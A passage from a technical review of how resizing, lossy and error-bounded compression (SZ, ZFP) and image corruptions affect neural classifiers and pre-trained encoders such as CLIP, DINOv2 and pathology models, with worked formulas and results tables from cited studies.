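Developers can vary the preprocessing during training if their classifier has to work with software they do not control. Wang and colleagues trained a network with one of their six resizing methods chosen at random each time. It scored between 75.8 and 76.4 per cent on all six, a range of 0.7 points, while the scores of the network trained only on Pillow bilinear images varied by 4.5 points. It was 0.4 points less accurate than that network on Pillow bilinear images. Mixing decoders during training reduced the accuracy differences between them to about 0.1 points. Both tests used only methods that had appeared in training, so it is unclear how well the benefit extends to an unfamiliar library.

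More general remedies worked less well. In *SysNoise*, standard augmentation methods reduced the loss of accuracy from changing decoders but not from changing the resizing method. Adversarial training increased both losses. Wang and colleagues had found that adversarial training narrowed the differences between resizing methods, but at the strongest setting it reduced the network's accuracy from about 76 to 53 per cent.

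*SysNoise* also tested a method that adjusts a network during use to make its predictions more confident. With this method, ResNet-50's average accuracy loss from a change in resizing rose from 0.75 to 4.7 points. The researchers suggest that the adjustment did more harm than the original differences because those differences were so small.

### Records of past processing

None of these methods can recreate a pipeline if nobody recorded its steps. Shimron and colleagues ask database curators to describe every processing step, and ask researchers to report the steps and estimate their effect by simulation. For MRI images without this record, they recommend looking for signs of zero-padding in k-space and cropping the padded region.

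A useful record of a classifier's training images would include their original dimensions, the method and library version used for each resize, and the quality setting of every lossy save. The final dimensions and file type are not enough, because a 256-by-256 PNG stores its pixels without loss, but those pixels may come from a heavily compressed JPEG that someone shrank with nearest-neighbour resizing.

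## Error-bounded compression of scientific arrays

*Error-bounded* compressors let the user limit how far any decoded pixel may differ from the original, which JPEG does not. SZ and ZFP are the two most widely used. A small enough error bound can prevent any changes in the predicted class, but that bound is usually much tighter than a classifier needs.

### Why simulations and instruments do not use JPEG

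Climate models, fluid simulations and many detectors produce floating-point numbers, which record a value's leading digits and its scale separately. One array can therefore hold both 0.0003 and 40,000. Ordinary JPEG files hold 8-bit integers, which have only 256 levels. Fitting values from 0 to 1,000 into those levels gives steps of about 3.9, so values below about 2 become zero before JPEG compression begins. Many scientific arrays also have three or more dimensions, while a JPEG image has two.

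Lossless compression saves little space because the last digits of most floating-point measurements are close to random. Alhumaidi, Skiadopoulos and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Deep Neural Networks Improve Compression of Very Large Scientific Data?* that lossless compression rarely shrinks scientific data by more than a factor of two.

The largest scientific projects produce so much data that they need strong compression. *Lossy Compression of Scientific Data* (Cappello, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the output of three rounds of an international comparison of climate models as 40 terabytes, 2 petabytes and 28 petabytes. Instruments have the same problem. *Understanding The Effectiveness of Lossy Compression in Machine Learning Training Sets* (Underwood, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) estimates that downloading the data from a five-minute experiment at an upgraded X-ray source would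 take nearly two years in a developing country.

Few climate researchers use SZ or ZFP. Cappello and colleagues explain that the institutions that run the models often don't know how other scientists will analyse the output, so they can't tell which details are safe to lose.

### How SZ enforces the bound

SZ predicts each value from its neighbours, rounds the difference between the true value and the prediction, and stores the result as an integer. Let *t* be the true value, *p* the prediction and ε the error bound. The rounding step is 2ε, and

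*q* = (*t* − *p*)/2ε, rounded to the nearest integer

decoded value = *p* + 2ε*q*

Suppose the prediction is 10.0, the true value is 10.37 and the bound is 0.1, so the step is 0.2. The remainder of 0.37 is 1.85 steps, which rounds to 2. The decoder makes the same prediction, adds two steps and gets 10.0 + 0.4 = 10.4, an error of 0.03. Rounding moves a number by at most half a step, so a poor prediction makes the integer larger and the file bigger but can't push the error above 0.1.

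The decoder has no access to the original values, so the encoder must also predict from decoded ones. Suppose the step size is 0.2 and the prediction is the previous value, which was 10.08 but decodes as 10.0. If the encoder subtracted 10.08 from the next value, 10.37, the remainder would be 0.29, or 1.45 steps, and the file would store 1. The decoder would add one step to 10.0 and get 10.2, an error of 0.17. Subtracting the decoded 10.0 instead leaves 0.37, which rounds to two steps, so the decoder gets 10.4, an error of 0.03.

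The last stage, entropy coding, is lossless. It gives short codes to common integers and long codes to rare ones. In a smooth array most predictions are good, so most of the integers are 0, and each may need only a bit or two instead of the original 32. When a prediction is too far off, SZ stores the value exactly. Noise limits the saving because it is unpredictable. If the noise is many steps wide, the integers scatter over many values, and doubling the bound saves only about one bit per number.

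ZFP divides the array into small blocks, 4 by 4 in two dimensions, and transforms each one, much as JPEG does, instead of predicting values. It then drops the least significant bits of the results. Only its fixed-accuracy mode lets the user set the largest permitted difference between an original value and its decoded value. The other two modes fix either the number of bits per value or the number of leading bits kept.

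SZ offers several kinds of error bound. An absolute bound of 0.1 allows an error of up to 0.1 in every value. A range-relative bound of 0.1 per cent allows an error of up to 1 in an array that runs from 0 to 1,000. A pointwise relative bound of 1 per cent allows an error of up to 10 in a value of 1,000 but only 0.005 in a value of 0.5, so it suits arrays whose small values matter.

*Lessons Learned on the Path to Guaranteeing the Error Bound* (Fallin and Burtscher, 2024) reports that many error-bounded compressors occasionally exceed their bound. Rounding in floating-point sums, for example, can push a value at the edge of the permitted range just outside it. A compressor can prevent this by decoding each value during compression and storing an exact copy of any that would exceed the bound. Fallin and Burtscher built a compressor that guarantees its bound with no appreciable loss of speed.

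### When a bound rules out a flip

Suppose the difference between any two of a classifier's scores can change by at most *L* times the largest change to any pixel. With an error bound of ε, the margin can then fall by at most *L*ε. A correct prediction with margin *m* can't flip if

ε < *m*/*L*

With *m* = 0.5 and *L* = 100, the bound must be below 0.005. The linear classifier in the earlier worked example has the same limit, with *L* equal to the sum of the sensitivities' absolute values.

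The condition also works without labels if *m* is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. With *L* = 100 and a bound of 0.002, compression cannot change a prediction with a gap above 0.2. If 5 per cent of an archive's images have gaps of 0.2 or less, at most 5 per cent of its predictions can change. If a decoded image has a gap above 0.2, the original must also have had the same predicted class. Users can therefore check whether a prediction was preserved even after the originals have been deleted.

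The error bound and *L* must refer to the same set of values, either those in the stored file or those the network receives. If software divides an array by 10,000 before classification, a limit of 0.005 at the network's input corresponds to 50 units in the stored file. Astronomy software often stretches faint values, which makes the same stored error larger in the dark parts of the network's input than in the bright parts.

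### Why the guarantee is stricter than necessary

The guarantee covers the case in which every pixel has the largest permitted error in the most harmful direction. Compression errors are not selected this way. In the earlier example, with 10,000 pixels of sensitivity 0.01 or −0.01, suppose the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. The standard deviation of the change in margin is then ε/√3. At a bound of 0.1, twenty times the guaranteed limit, this is 0.058, so a change large enough to overcome a margin of 0.5 would be nearly nine standard deviations.

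Real compression errors are not fully independent, so this calculation can be too optimistic.

The pattern of errors also differs between compressors with the same bound. Alhumaidi and colleagues replaced SZ's predictor with neural networks trained on weather data and tested them on about 1.7 terabytes of climate records. At equal bounds, one network's average error was up to 91 per cent lower than that of SZ3.1, whose errors tended to form structured patterns. When a prediction is already within the bound, the compressor stores 0 and leaves the prediction's error uncorrected, so better predictions leave smaller errors. But SZ3.1 produced the smallest files overall, because the differences between its predictions and the data were easier to encode.

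Images near the decision boundary need an even tighter error bound. When *L* is 100, an image with a margin of 0.01 needs a bound below 0.0001. A bound that protects every prediction in an archive therefore has to be small enough for the image with the smallest margin.

*L* is also hard to calculate. Most networks set negative sums to zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given image. For each pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear classifier whose sensitivities are easy to calculate. But a thousand units have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and *L* depends on the most sensitive one that an image can produce. Researchers can calculate an upper limit on *L* layer by layer, but for an ordinary deep network it may be far too high to be useful.

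### Setting the bound from the network's output

*Understanding and Estimating Error Propagation in Neural Networks for Scientific Data Analysis* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the layer-by-layer method to choose a compressor's error bound. The user states how much the network's output may change, and the method works backwards from that limit to the error permitted in the input.

The calculation uses each layer's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a change, measured by the L2 norm. For a plain stack of layers with common activation functions, the change in the output is at most

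‖Δ*y*‖₂ ≤ σ₁ × σ₂ × … × σₙ × ‖Δ*x*‖₂

where Δ*x* is the change in the input and σ₁ to σₙ are the spectral norms. Shortcuts that skip layers add further terms.

The product grows quickly with depth. For 18 layers, the limit is 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, if each layer has a spectral norm of 2, and about 5.6 if each has a norm of 1.1. The real effect is usually much smaller than the limit, because the change that one layer amplifies most is rarely the one that the next layer amplifies most.

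He and colleagues therefore trained their networks with a penalty on large spectral norms. One was a ResNet18 that sorts 16-bit satellite images into ten types of land use. They compressed its input with SZ, ZFP and MGARD. The measured change in the output always stayed below the calculated limit, by about a factor of ten. That is close for a worst-case calculation, but it depends on the special training, so it does not apply to an ordinary downloaded network.

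The team measured changes in output rather than accuracy or flips, but their method can be combined with the no-flip condition. If no score can change by more than 0.1, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 0.2, so a prediction cannot flip if its top two scores differ by more than 0.2.

The resulting bound can still be very small. In a single-band image of 224 by 224 pixels, an error of ε in every pixel has an L2 norm of 224ε. Even with the low limit of 5.6, the gap between two scores could shrink by √2 × 5.6 × 224ε, or about 1,770ε. With a margin of 0.5, the bound would then have to be below 0.0003 on pixel values from 0 to 1, which is less than a tenth of a grey level in an 8-bit image.

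A very tight error bound can also cancel the gain in speed. Compression made loading data up to ten times faster when a relative output error of 0.001 was allowed. At the tightest settings, loading files compressed with SZ or MGARD could take longer than reading the uncompressed files, because decompression was so slow.

Some compressors can guarantee the accuracy of a chosen result, such as an average over a region, instead of only the individual values. *TOPIQ* (2026) points out that users have to choose the result and the region before compressing the data. Bounds based on a classifier have a similar problem, since an archive may outlast the network its bound was set for. *TOPIQ* instead stores a summary of the compression errors and uses it to estimate a confidence interval, rather than a guaranteed bound, for a result the user chooses later.

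In practice, most users will have to try several bounds and measure the effects. Mumenin, Underwood and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCQ*, found that testing ten bounds with SZ3 on a 512 by 512 by 512 array took up to 250 seconds for a single measure of image similarity. They trained a neural network to predict such measures instead, and its average error was below 10 per cent in 272 of 285 cases. The network predicts PSNR, structural similarity and compression ratio, but not flips. PSNR and structural similarity can be poor guides to a classifier's accuracy, as they were for the wrist X-rays.

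### Training on compressed tables

An error bound too loose to guarantee anything may still do little harm, especially if the training data are compressed too. Underwood and colleagues tested this on seven applications with 17 data reduction methods, including lossless compression, lower numerical precision, random sampling and several modes of SZ and ZFP. The study is partly dated because it used SZ 2.1, which SZ3 has since succeeded.

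The team compressed and decompressed both the training and the validation data, so the two always matched. They concluded that error-bounded compression can improve the compression ratio by 50 to 100 times while lowering the quality of the results by 1 per cent or less. In the classification tasks, they measured quality by accuracy or a combination of precision and recall. In the other applications, they measured it by the fit of predicted superconducting temperatures or the error in reconstructed X-ray images.

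The classification tasks all had two classes, and none used images:

| Task | Examples | Values per example | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle-NT3 (whether a drug will treat a tumour) | 1,120 | 60,483 | Convolutional network |
| Advertisement | 3,279 | 1,558 | Support vector machine |
| Buzz | 140,707 | 77 | Support vector machine |

A *support vector machine* is an older kind of classifier that finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. Only the Candle network resembles an image classifier, but it slides its weights along a list of numbers rather than across an image.

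The space saved at a given error bound varied widely between datasets. The next table gives SZ's compression ratios for larger versions of the Candle and X-ray reconstruction data.

| Bound, as a fraction of the range | Candle | X-ray reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.00001 | 35.2 | 10.7 |
| 0.0001 | 201.5 | 40.5 |

These ratios come from a test of transfer speed, so they do not show which bounds left accuracy unchanged.

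As the error bound grew, SZ lowered quality gradually, while ZFP had little effect up to a certain point and then made quality collapse. That point differed between datasets and was hard to predict, so ZFP users need to test settings slightly beyond the one they choose to make sure that a small change in the data won't cause a collapse.

SZ worked best when each column of a table had its own bound. Suppose one column runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000. A bound of 0.01 per cent of the whole table's range allows an error of 1, which can erase the first column. The two support vector machine tasks used a single bound for the whole table, so separate bounds might have improved their results. For the same reason, separate bounds may also help when the bands of a satellite or telescope image differ greatly in brightness.

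*The Bearable Lightness of Big Data* (2022) covers a task closer to image classification. Its networks classified every point in data from a large fluid simulation, and they were robust to compression errors when trained and tested on compressed data. Like the neutrino networks, they labelled each point separately, so the result may not hold for a network that gives a whole image one label.

### Compression and the randomness of training

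Two networks trained on identical data usually differ slightly, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the examples. If one network is trained on original data and another on compressed data, any difference between them may therefore come from this randomness alone. *Quantifying the Impact of Lossy Compression on Neural Generative Surrogate Modeling* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to separate the effect of compression from that of randomness.

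The study examined *surrogate models*, networks that imitate a slow simulation, rather than classifiers. These models take a set of physical parameters and output a set of images showing quantities such as density, pressure and velocity. The study's two simulations, both of mixing fluids, produced 450 and 893 gigabytes of training data, which the team compressed with ZFP.

For each simulation, the team trained five networks on the original data. They considered compression harmless if the results of a network trained on compressed data fell within the spread of those five networks' results. They compared the networks' outputs with the real simulations by PSNR and, for the first simulation, by total mass, momentum and the thickness of the layer where the fluids mix.

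For the first simulation, networks trained on data compressed by factors of 7.4, 11.5 and 23.7 were almost indistinguishable from the others. At a factor of 32, the mass and the sideways momentum were clearly wrong, and some images lost features or were blurred. The second simulation showed no visible loss of PSNR even at a factor of 39, the highest the team tested, so its compression limit may be higher.

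The test can miss small losses. Even if training on compressed data made every network slightly worse, a single such network could still fall within the normal spread. Training several networks at each compression level and comparing their average performance would detect smaller effects.

The team also found a way to choose the bound without training a network at every setting. They first train one network on the original data and measure its average error on each example. They then repeatedly double ZFP's error bound for that example, as long as the average compression error stays below the network's error. They reason that compression can safely remove detail the network could not learn anyway. To check this, they trained a second network on the first one's output, and the two networks had almost the same errors. This method produced the factor of 23.7.

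Compression also made training up to three times faster when the data were on a slow file system. On the fastest of the three systems tested, training was quickest with the original data, because decompression took longer than reading the larger files.

The rule for choosing the bound does not apply directly to classifiers. A surrogate's output is in the same units as its training data, so the team could compare its error with the compression error. A classifier outputs scores, which are not in the same units as pixel values. A faint detail that hardly affects the average error may also determine the class.

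The comparison with repeated training can also be applied to images. A team could train a classifier several times on original images and several times on compressed ones, then compare the accuracies and the number of predictions that differ between networks. In the mammogram study, this would have shown whether the ResNet18's better score with mild compression was more than chance.

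## Pre-trained image encoders under compression, blur and noise

Many image classifiers are now a small layer on top of a large network that another organisation trained. This network, called an *encoder*, turns each image into an embedding. A laboratory downloads the encoder and trains only the last layer on its own labels. A team that classifies tumours and one that classifies galaxies may use the same encoder, so if compression shifts its embeddings, both classifiers receive the shifted embeddings.

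CLIP and DINOv2 are two widely used families of encoder. OpenAI trained CLIP's image and text encoders on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption have similar embeddings. CLIP can therefore classify images without labelled examples (zero-shot classification). A program embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions or labels, so it needs an added layer to assign classes.

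### Nine corruptions of ordinary photographs

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, applied nine corruptions, each at five evenly spaced settings, to the inputs of four CLIP and two DINOv2 encoders. They measured accuracy for the best classifier of each kind, which were CLIP ViT-L/14 without further training and DINOv2 ViT-g/14 with a trained layer. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet and on Food101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes.

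| Corruption | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| JPEG, quality 30 to 70 | 65.1% | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.2% |
| Brightness | 66.3% | 85.7% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Elastic stretching | 63.5% | 85.0% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
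| Fog | 66.0% | 86.1% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

These figures come from the paper's tables, which its text contradicts in two places. The text gives DINOv2's loss on food photographs with simulated frost as 3.3 percentage points, but the table shows 9.1. According to the text, defocus blur was also the most damaging corruption for both classifiers on ImageNet, but the tables show a larger loss for CLIP under glass blur.

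DINOv2's accuracy fell by fewer percentage points than CLIP's, but it made fewer mistakes to begin with. Glass blur raised CLIP's error rate on ImageNet from 31.6 to 41.0 per cent and DINOv2's from 13.4 to 17.1 per cent, a relative increase of nearly 30 per cent in both cases. JPEG compression increased CLIP's errors by about 10 per cent and DINOv2's by about 15 per cent. The DINOv2 encoder is also nearly four times as large as CLIP's, and its last layer was trained on ImageNet's labels, so the comparison can't show which training method makes an encoder more robust.

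### How far an embedding moves

Liu and colleagues also measured how far corruption moves an image's embedding, which requires no labels. They scale every embedding to length 1, so all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. For each image and type of corruption, they compare the embeddings of all the versions, including the original, in three ways:

- The angle measure is (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the smallest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between any two of the embeddings.
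- The distance measure is half the largest straight-line distance between any two of them.
- The *DivergenceRadius* is the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all.

Each measure runs from 0, when the embedding does not move at all, to 1.

The distance measure is the square root of the angle measure. For two embeddings *a* and *b* of length 1,

‖*a* − *b*‖² = ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² − 2*a*·*b* = 2 − 2*c*

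so half the distance is ½√(2 − 2*c*), which equals √((1 − *c*)/2). With a cosine similarity of 0.9, the angle measure is 0.05 and the distance measure is √0.05, or about 0.22. The second number looks much worse, but both always rank images in the same order.

The ball differs from the other two measures when embeddings spread in several directions. Three embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle have an angle measure of 0.75 and a distance measure of 0.87, but the smallest ball around them has a radius of 1. Liu and colleagues prefer the ball because it reaches its maximum whenever the embeddings spread evenly around the centre. Ordinary corruptions produce radii far below that maximum. Under JPEG, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.038 for the DINOv2 encoder of the same size. A standard theorem of geometry also limits the radius to between 1 and √2 times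 the distance measure. The three measures therefore have to agree closely, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

By these measures, CLIP's vision transformers were more robust than its ResNets of similar size under every corruption. The outputs of larger CLIP encoders generally shifted more than those of smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 encoder's outputs shifted less than the smaller one's. DINOv2 outputs shifted less than those of equal-sized CLIP encoders under six corruptions, including JPEG compression and noise, but more under defocus blur, elastic stretching and frost.

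### What the distances predict

Corruptions that moved the embeddings further also reduced accuracy more. Across the nine corruptions, the correlation between average embedding shift and average accuracy loss was 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the dataset, classifier and measure of shift. Each correlation is based on only nine points. Within a single corruption, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the shift increased, and a line fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half with little error.

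Fitting that line requires labelled images. The line also predicts accuracy on corrupted images, not the drop in accuracy that corruption causes, and some of the images whose embeddings move furthest may be ones the classifier got wrong before corruption. Even so, an archive without labels could use the measure to choose which images to check by hand after compression.

Distances are a poorer guide for comparing one encoder with another, as they were with the galaxy networks. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (Chen, Namboodiri and Padget, 2023), an earlier study, provides a rough check. It tested nine CLIP encoders on JPEG images from CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows average precision over the ten classes for two of the encoders.

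| Dataset and encoder | Original | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 90.5% | 77.0% | 65.7% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L/14 (larger) | 95.4% | 86.0% | 77.4% | 61.3% |
| STL-10, ViT-B/16 | 98.3% | 97.1% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| STL-10, ViT-L/14 (larger) | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 95.9% |

The larger encoder lost less precision at every quality level, although Liu and colleagues found that its embeddings move further under JPEG compression. The two studies used different photographs, so they only weakly suggest that more movement doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

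The heavy losses on CIFAR-10 are probably due largely to image size. JPEG divides a CIFAR-10 image into only 16 blocks, each covering a sizeable part of the object, while it divides a 96-by-96-pixel STL-10 image into 144.

### Earlier work on CLIP

Liu and colleagues go too far in describing their work as the first systematic study of how robust such encoders are to common perturbations. Besides the JPEG study of 2023, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested CLIP on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and found it no more robust than standard ImageNet networks. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) covered 51 zero-shot CLIP models, though it varied factors such as pose, lighting and background rather than adding noise or compression. Liu and colleagues add a set of label-free measures, which they apply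 to two families of encoder and compare with accuracy.

In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) examined CLIP's embeddings under 15 corruptions at five severities. They measured the separation between classes as the average squared distance between each class's mean embedding and the overall mean. This between-class variance shrank as severity rose. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.98 over 76 test conditions on small photographs in 100 classes.

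Their explanation starts from the fixed length of the embedding. If corruption adds its own pattern to the embedding, rescaling to length 1 leaves less room for everything else. In a simplified model with two classes, the between-class variance is

*V* = *m* / (*m* + *b* + *s*²*q*)

where *m* is the strength of the information about the class, *b* that of unrelated content such as the background, *s* the severity and *q* the strength of the corruption's pattern and noise. With *m* and *b* both 1 and *q* equal to 2, the variance is 0.5 for a clean image and 0.25 at a severity of 1. The information about the class is still there, but it makes up a smaller share of the embedding.

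Bao and colleagues use this to adapt CLIP while it is in use. Their method adjusts the weights of CLIP's normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, so that the classes it predicts move further apart. They report consistent gains on several sets of corrupted images. The method relies on CLIP's own predictions, so in theory it helps only while those predictions depend mostly on the class rather than the background or noise.

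### Traces of compression and cameras

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that a photograph's compression setting often remains in its embedding, even though it has nothing to do with the subject. They tested 47 encoders in three groups: those trained on class labels, on images alone (including DINOv2), and on images with text (including CLIP). For each encoder, they trained one linear layer to identify how an image had been processed.

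The JPEG test had six settings, which combined three quality levels (75, 85 and 95) with two ways of storing colour. People can hardly see the differences between the resulting images. Guessing would identify the setting 17 per cent of the time, but some encoders trained with text allowed more than 80 per cent accuracy. The resizing method was harder to identify, though the best encoders still did well above chance.

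Camera settings left weaker traces. The team covered the central 95 per cent of each photograph to stop the layer from using the subject to predict the camera. For every encoder trained with text, the layer still identified the manufacturer from nine options with more than 20 per cent accuracy, and for some with more than 30 per cent. Random guessing would give 11 per cent.

To test when such traces change the predicted class, Ramos and colleagues gave each test image the class of its nearest neighbours among the training embeddings. As a baseline, they processed every image the same way. Giving the test image a different JPEG setting from all the training images lowered accuracy only slightly, as did assigning settings at random. The effect was large when the setting depended on the class. Accuracy fell when only training images of the wrong classes shared the test image's setting, because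 those images moved up among its nearest neighbours, but the trace helped when only images of the correct class shared it. JPEG had the strongest influence, followed by sharpening and resizing. Encoders trained with text were the most sensitive, and those trained on images alone were the least.

The team built these last two arrangements separately for each test image, so they are extreme. A milder version may explain why the chest X-ray classifier tended to label compressed images as COVID-19.

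A second experiment used 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene taken with a recent smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a program searched for its partner by comparing embeddings. All the encoders did worse when the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder went from ranking the partner first almost every time to doing so less than 85 per cent of the time.

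Augmentation is one likely reason for the difference between the groups. Encoders trained on images alone are usually trained with heavy colour changes and blurring, but CLIP was not. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type encoder with and without such alterations, and found that the alterations made the processing traces and their influence on predictions much weaker. This can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another encoder trained with text, has weaker JPEG traces without heavy augmentation. The results also qualify the idea, raised by LAION-C, that web training makes compression familiar, since an encoder can be trained on millions of JPEG files and still embed them according to their quality.

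### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models such as Qwen2.5-VL pass an image encoder's output to a language model, which answers in words. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested the effect of blur on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory, and SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many weights. Both models had handled the same 100 images correctly, and each failed on three of them after they were blurred.

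Three failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, so the test can't show whether the smaller model is equally robust. The same uncertainty applies to Erol's finding that 4-bit rounding made the larger model 3 percentage points more sensitive to blur. Both models are small enough to run on portable devices, and the largest current models may behave differently. Erol also cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

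### Pathology encoders across scanners

Scanning the same pathology slide on several machines gives a more realistic test than artificial corruption. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast-cancer slides on five scanners and tested 14 encoders on the images. The tissue was identical, so any difference came from the scanning.

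The AUROC often stayed stable, but most encoders' embeddings varied strongly with the scanner, and so did the calibration of the predictions. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the patients it gives a 70 per cent probability of disease do have the disease. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if one scanner raises every probability by 10 points, the AUROC doesn't change, but more patients cross a fixed threshold for treatment. None of the encoders was reliably robust, and neither their size nor their age predicted which did better.

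Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, compared 20 encoders on tissue from 34 medical centres. Their *robustness index* looks at each patch's nearest neighbours in the latent space:

robustness index = *SO* / (*SO* + *OS*)

*SO* counts neighbours of the same class from other centres, and *OS* counts neighbours of other classes from the same centre. If *SO* is 60 and *OS* is 40, the index is 0.6. All 20 encoders had robustness deficits. A simple classifier could also identify the medical centre of most patches from every encoder's embeddings, according to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*. Centres differ in staining and surgery as well as scanners, so a low index does not isolate the effect of pixel changes.

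Some tasks tolerate these differences better. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, the encoders UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were fairly robust to changes in stain and scanner, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

### Blood cells from four laboratories

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) reports much larger losses. Sharma and Tapadiva trained a layer on top of each of 15 encoders to sort white blood cells into five types, using images from one public dataset, and then tested each layer on three other datasets. The table gives the macro-F1 scores of four encoders. RedDino and DinoBloom-L specialise in blood cells.

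| Encoder | Same dataset | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| RedDino | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.986 | 0.557 | 0.568 | 0.290 |

The best encoder on the original dataset ranked tenth of 15 on MLL23, even though its training data included MLL23's images. The average gap between the classifiers' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.004 on the original dataset to 0.35 on the others. The datasets differ in stain, preparation and microscope as well as camera, so the losses are not due to image quality alone.

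DinoBloom's embeddings barely changed under simulated stain variation, yet its performance collapsed on the MLL23 dataset. Testing with artificial corruption would therefore not have revealed the problem. The largest measurable difference between the datasets was a shift in the average embedding.

Subtracting the new dataset's average embedding and rescaling the spread to match the old one helped when the five cell types were equally common, but lowered macro-F1 by about 0.07 with realistic proportions. Real blood contains mostly neutrophils, so the average lies close to the neutrophils' embeddings, and subtracting it removes information about the class. Sharma and Tapadiva instead averaged each predicted cell type separately and gave the types equal weight. This raised the mean score in all 18 combinations of dataset and class proportions they tested, by 0.059 on average, but recovered only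 a small part of the loss from switching datasets.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

Changing the encoder itself could help every classifier built on it. Liu and colleagues continued the training of CLIP ViT-L/14 on 20,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs and JPEG copies of them, minimising

*L* = −cos(new embedding of original, new embedding of copy) − λ cos(old embedding of original, new embedding of original)

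averaged over the photographs. The first term pulls the two versions of a photograph together. The second keeps the new encoder close to the old one, so that existing classifiers still work.

| λ | DivergenceRadius | Accuracy on uncompressed images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 67.99% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.31% |

Without the second term, compression hardly changed the embeddings, but accuracy was close to the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. With λ at 1, the radius fell from about 0.08 to 0.06 and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points.

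Liu and colleagues tried this on only one encoder and one corruption. They do not report the fine-tuned encoder's accuracy on compressed images, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning recovered any of the 3.3 points lost to JPEG compression.

Pathology researchers have tested similar remedies more thoroughly. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the mean robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings of one encoder, Phikon-v2, clustered by hospital, regardless of whether the tissue contained a metastasis. Afterwards, they clustered largely by diagnosis, although none of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning.

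The effect on actual tasks was smaller, with the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rising from 54.9 to 56.6. The paper's abstract reports a 43 per cent improvement in performance, but that figure comes from the encoders' ranks. Filiot and colleagues work for the company Waiv, and their paper does not explain the training method.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an open alternative that uses public scans of the same tissue samples, made with 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. In each training step, the encoder matches a patch to the same location under another stain or scanner, among 899 patches from other locations. All the candidates come from one scanner and stain, so the encoder can't use scanner differences to find the match. The training adjusts small added modules with less than 5 per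 cent as many weights as the encoder.

Across seven encoders, the robustness index rose by 0.05 to 0.37. On combinations that included a scanner or stain kept out of training, the encoders then found the matching patch among 256 candidates more than 99 per cent of the time across scanners and 88 to 93 per cent of the time across stains. This test was easier because it used the same tissue locations as training. The researchers used the robustness index to decide when to stop training, so its gains may be slightly overstated.

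Average nearest-neighbour accuracy on the three datasets used for the index changed by at most half a percentage point. Calibration worsened for several encoders, so a hospital that adopts a fine-tuned encoder would have to recheck its probability thresholds.

A laboratory that cannot alter its encoder can correct the embeddings instead. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, estimate a scanner's effect on one region of a slide from other regions of the same slide. Their correction, learned from slides scanned on more than one scanner, cut the average distance between embeddings from different scanners by 16 to 39 per cent.
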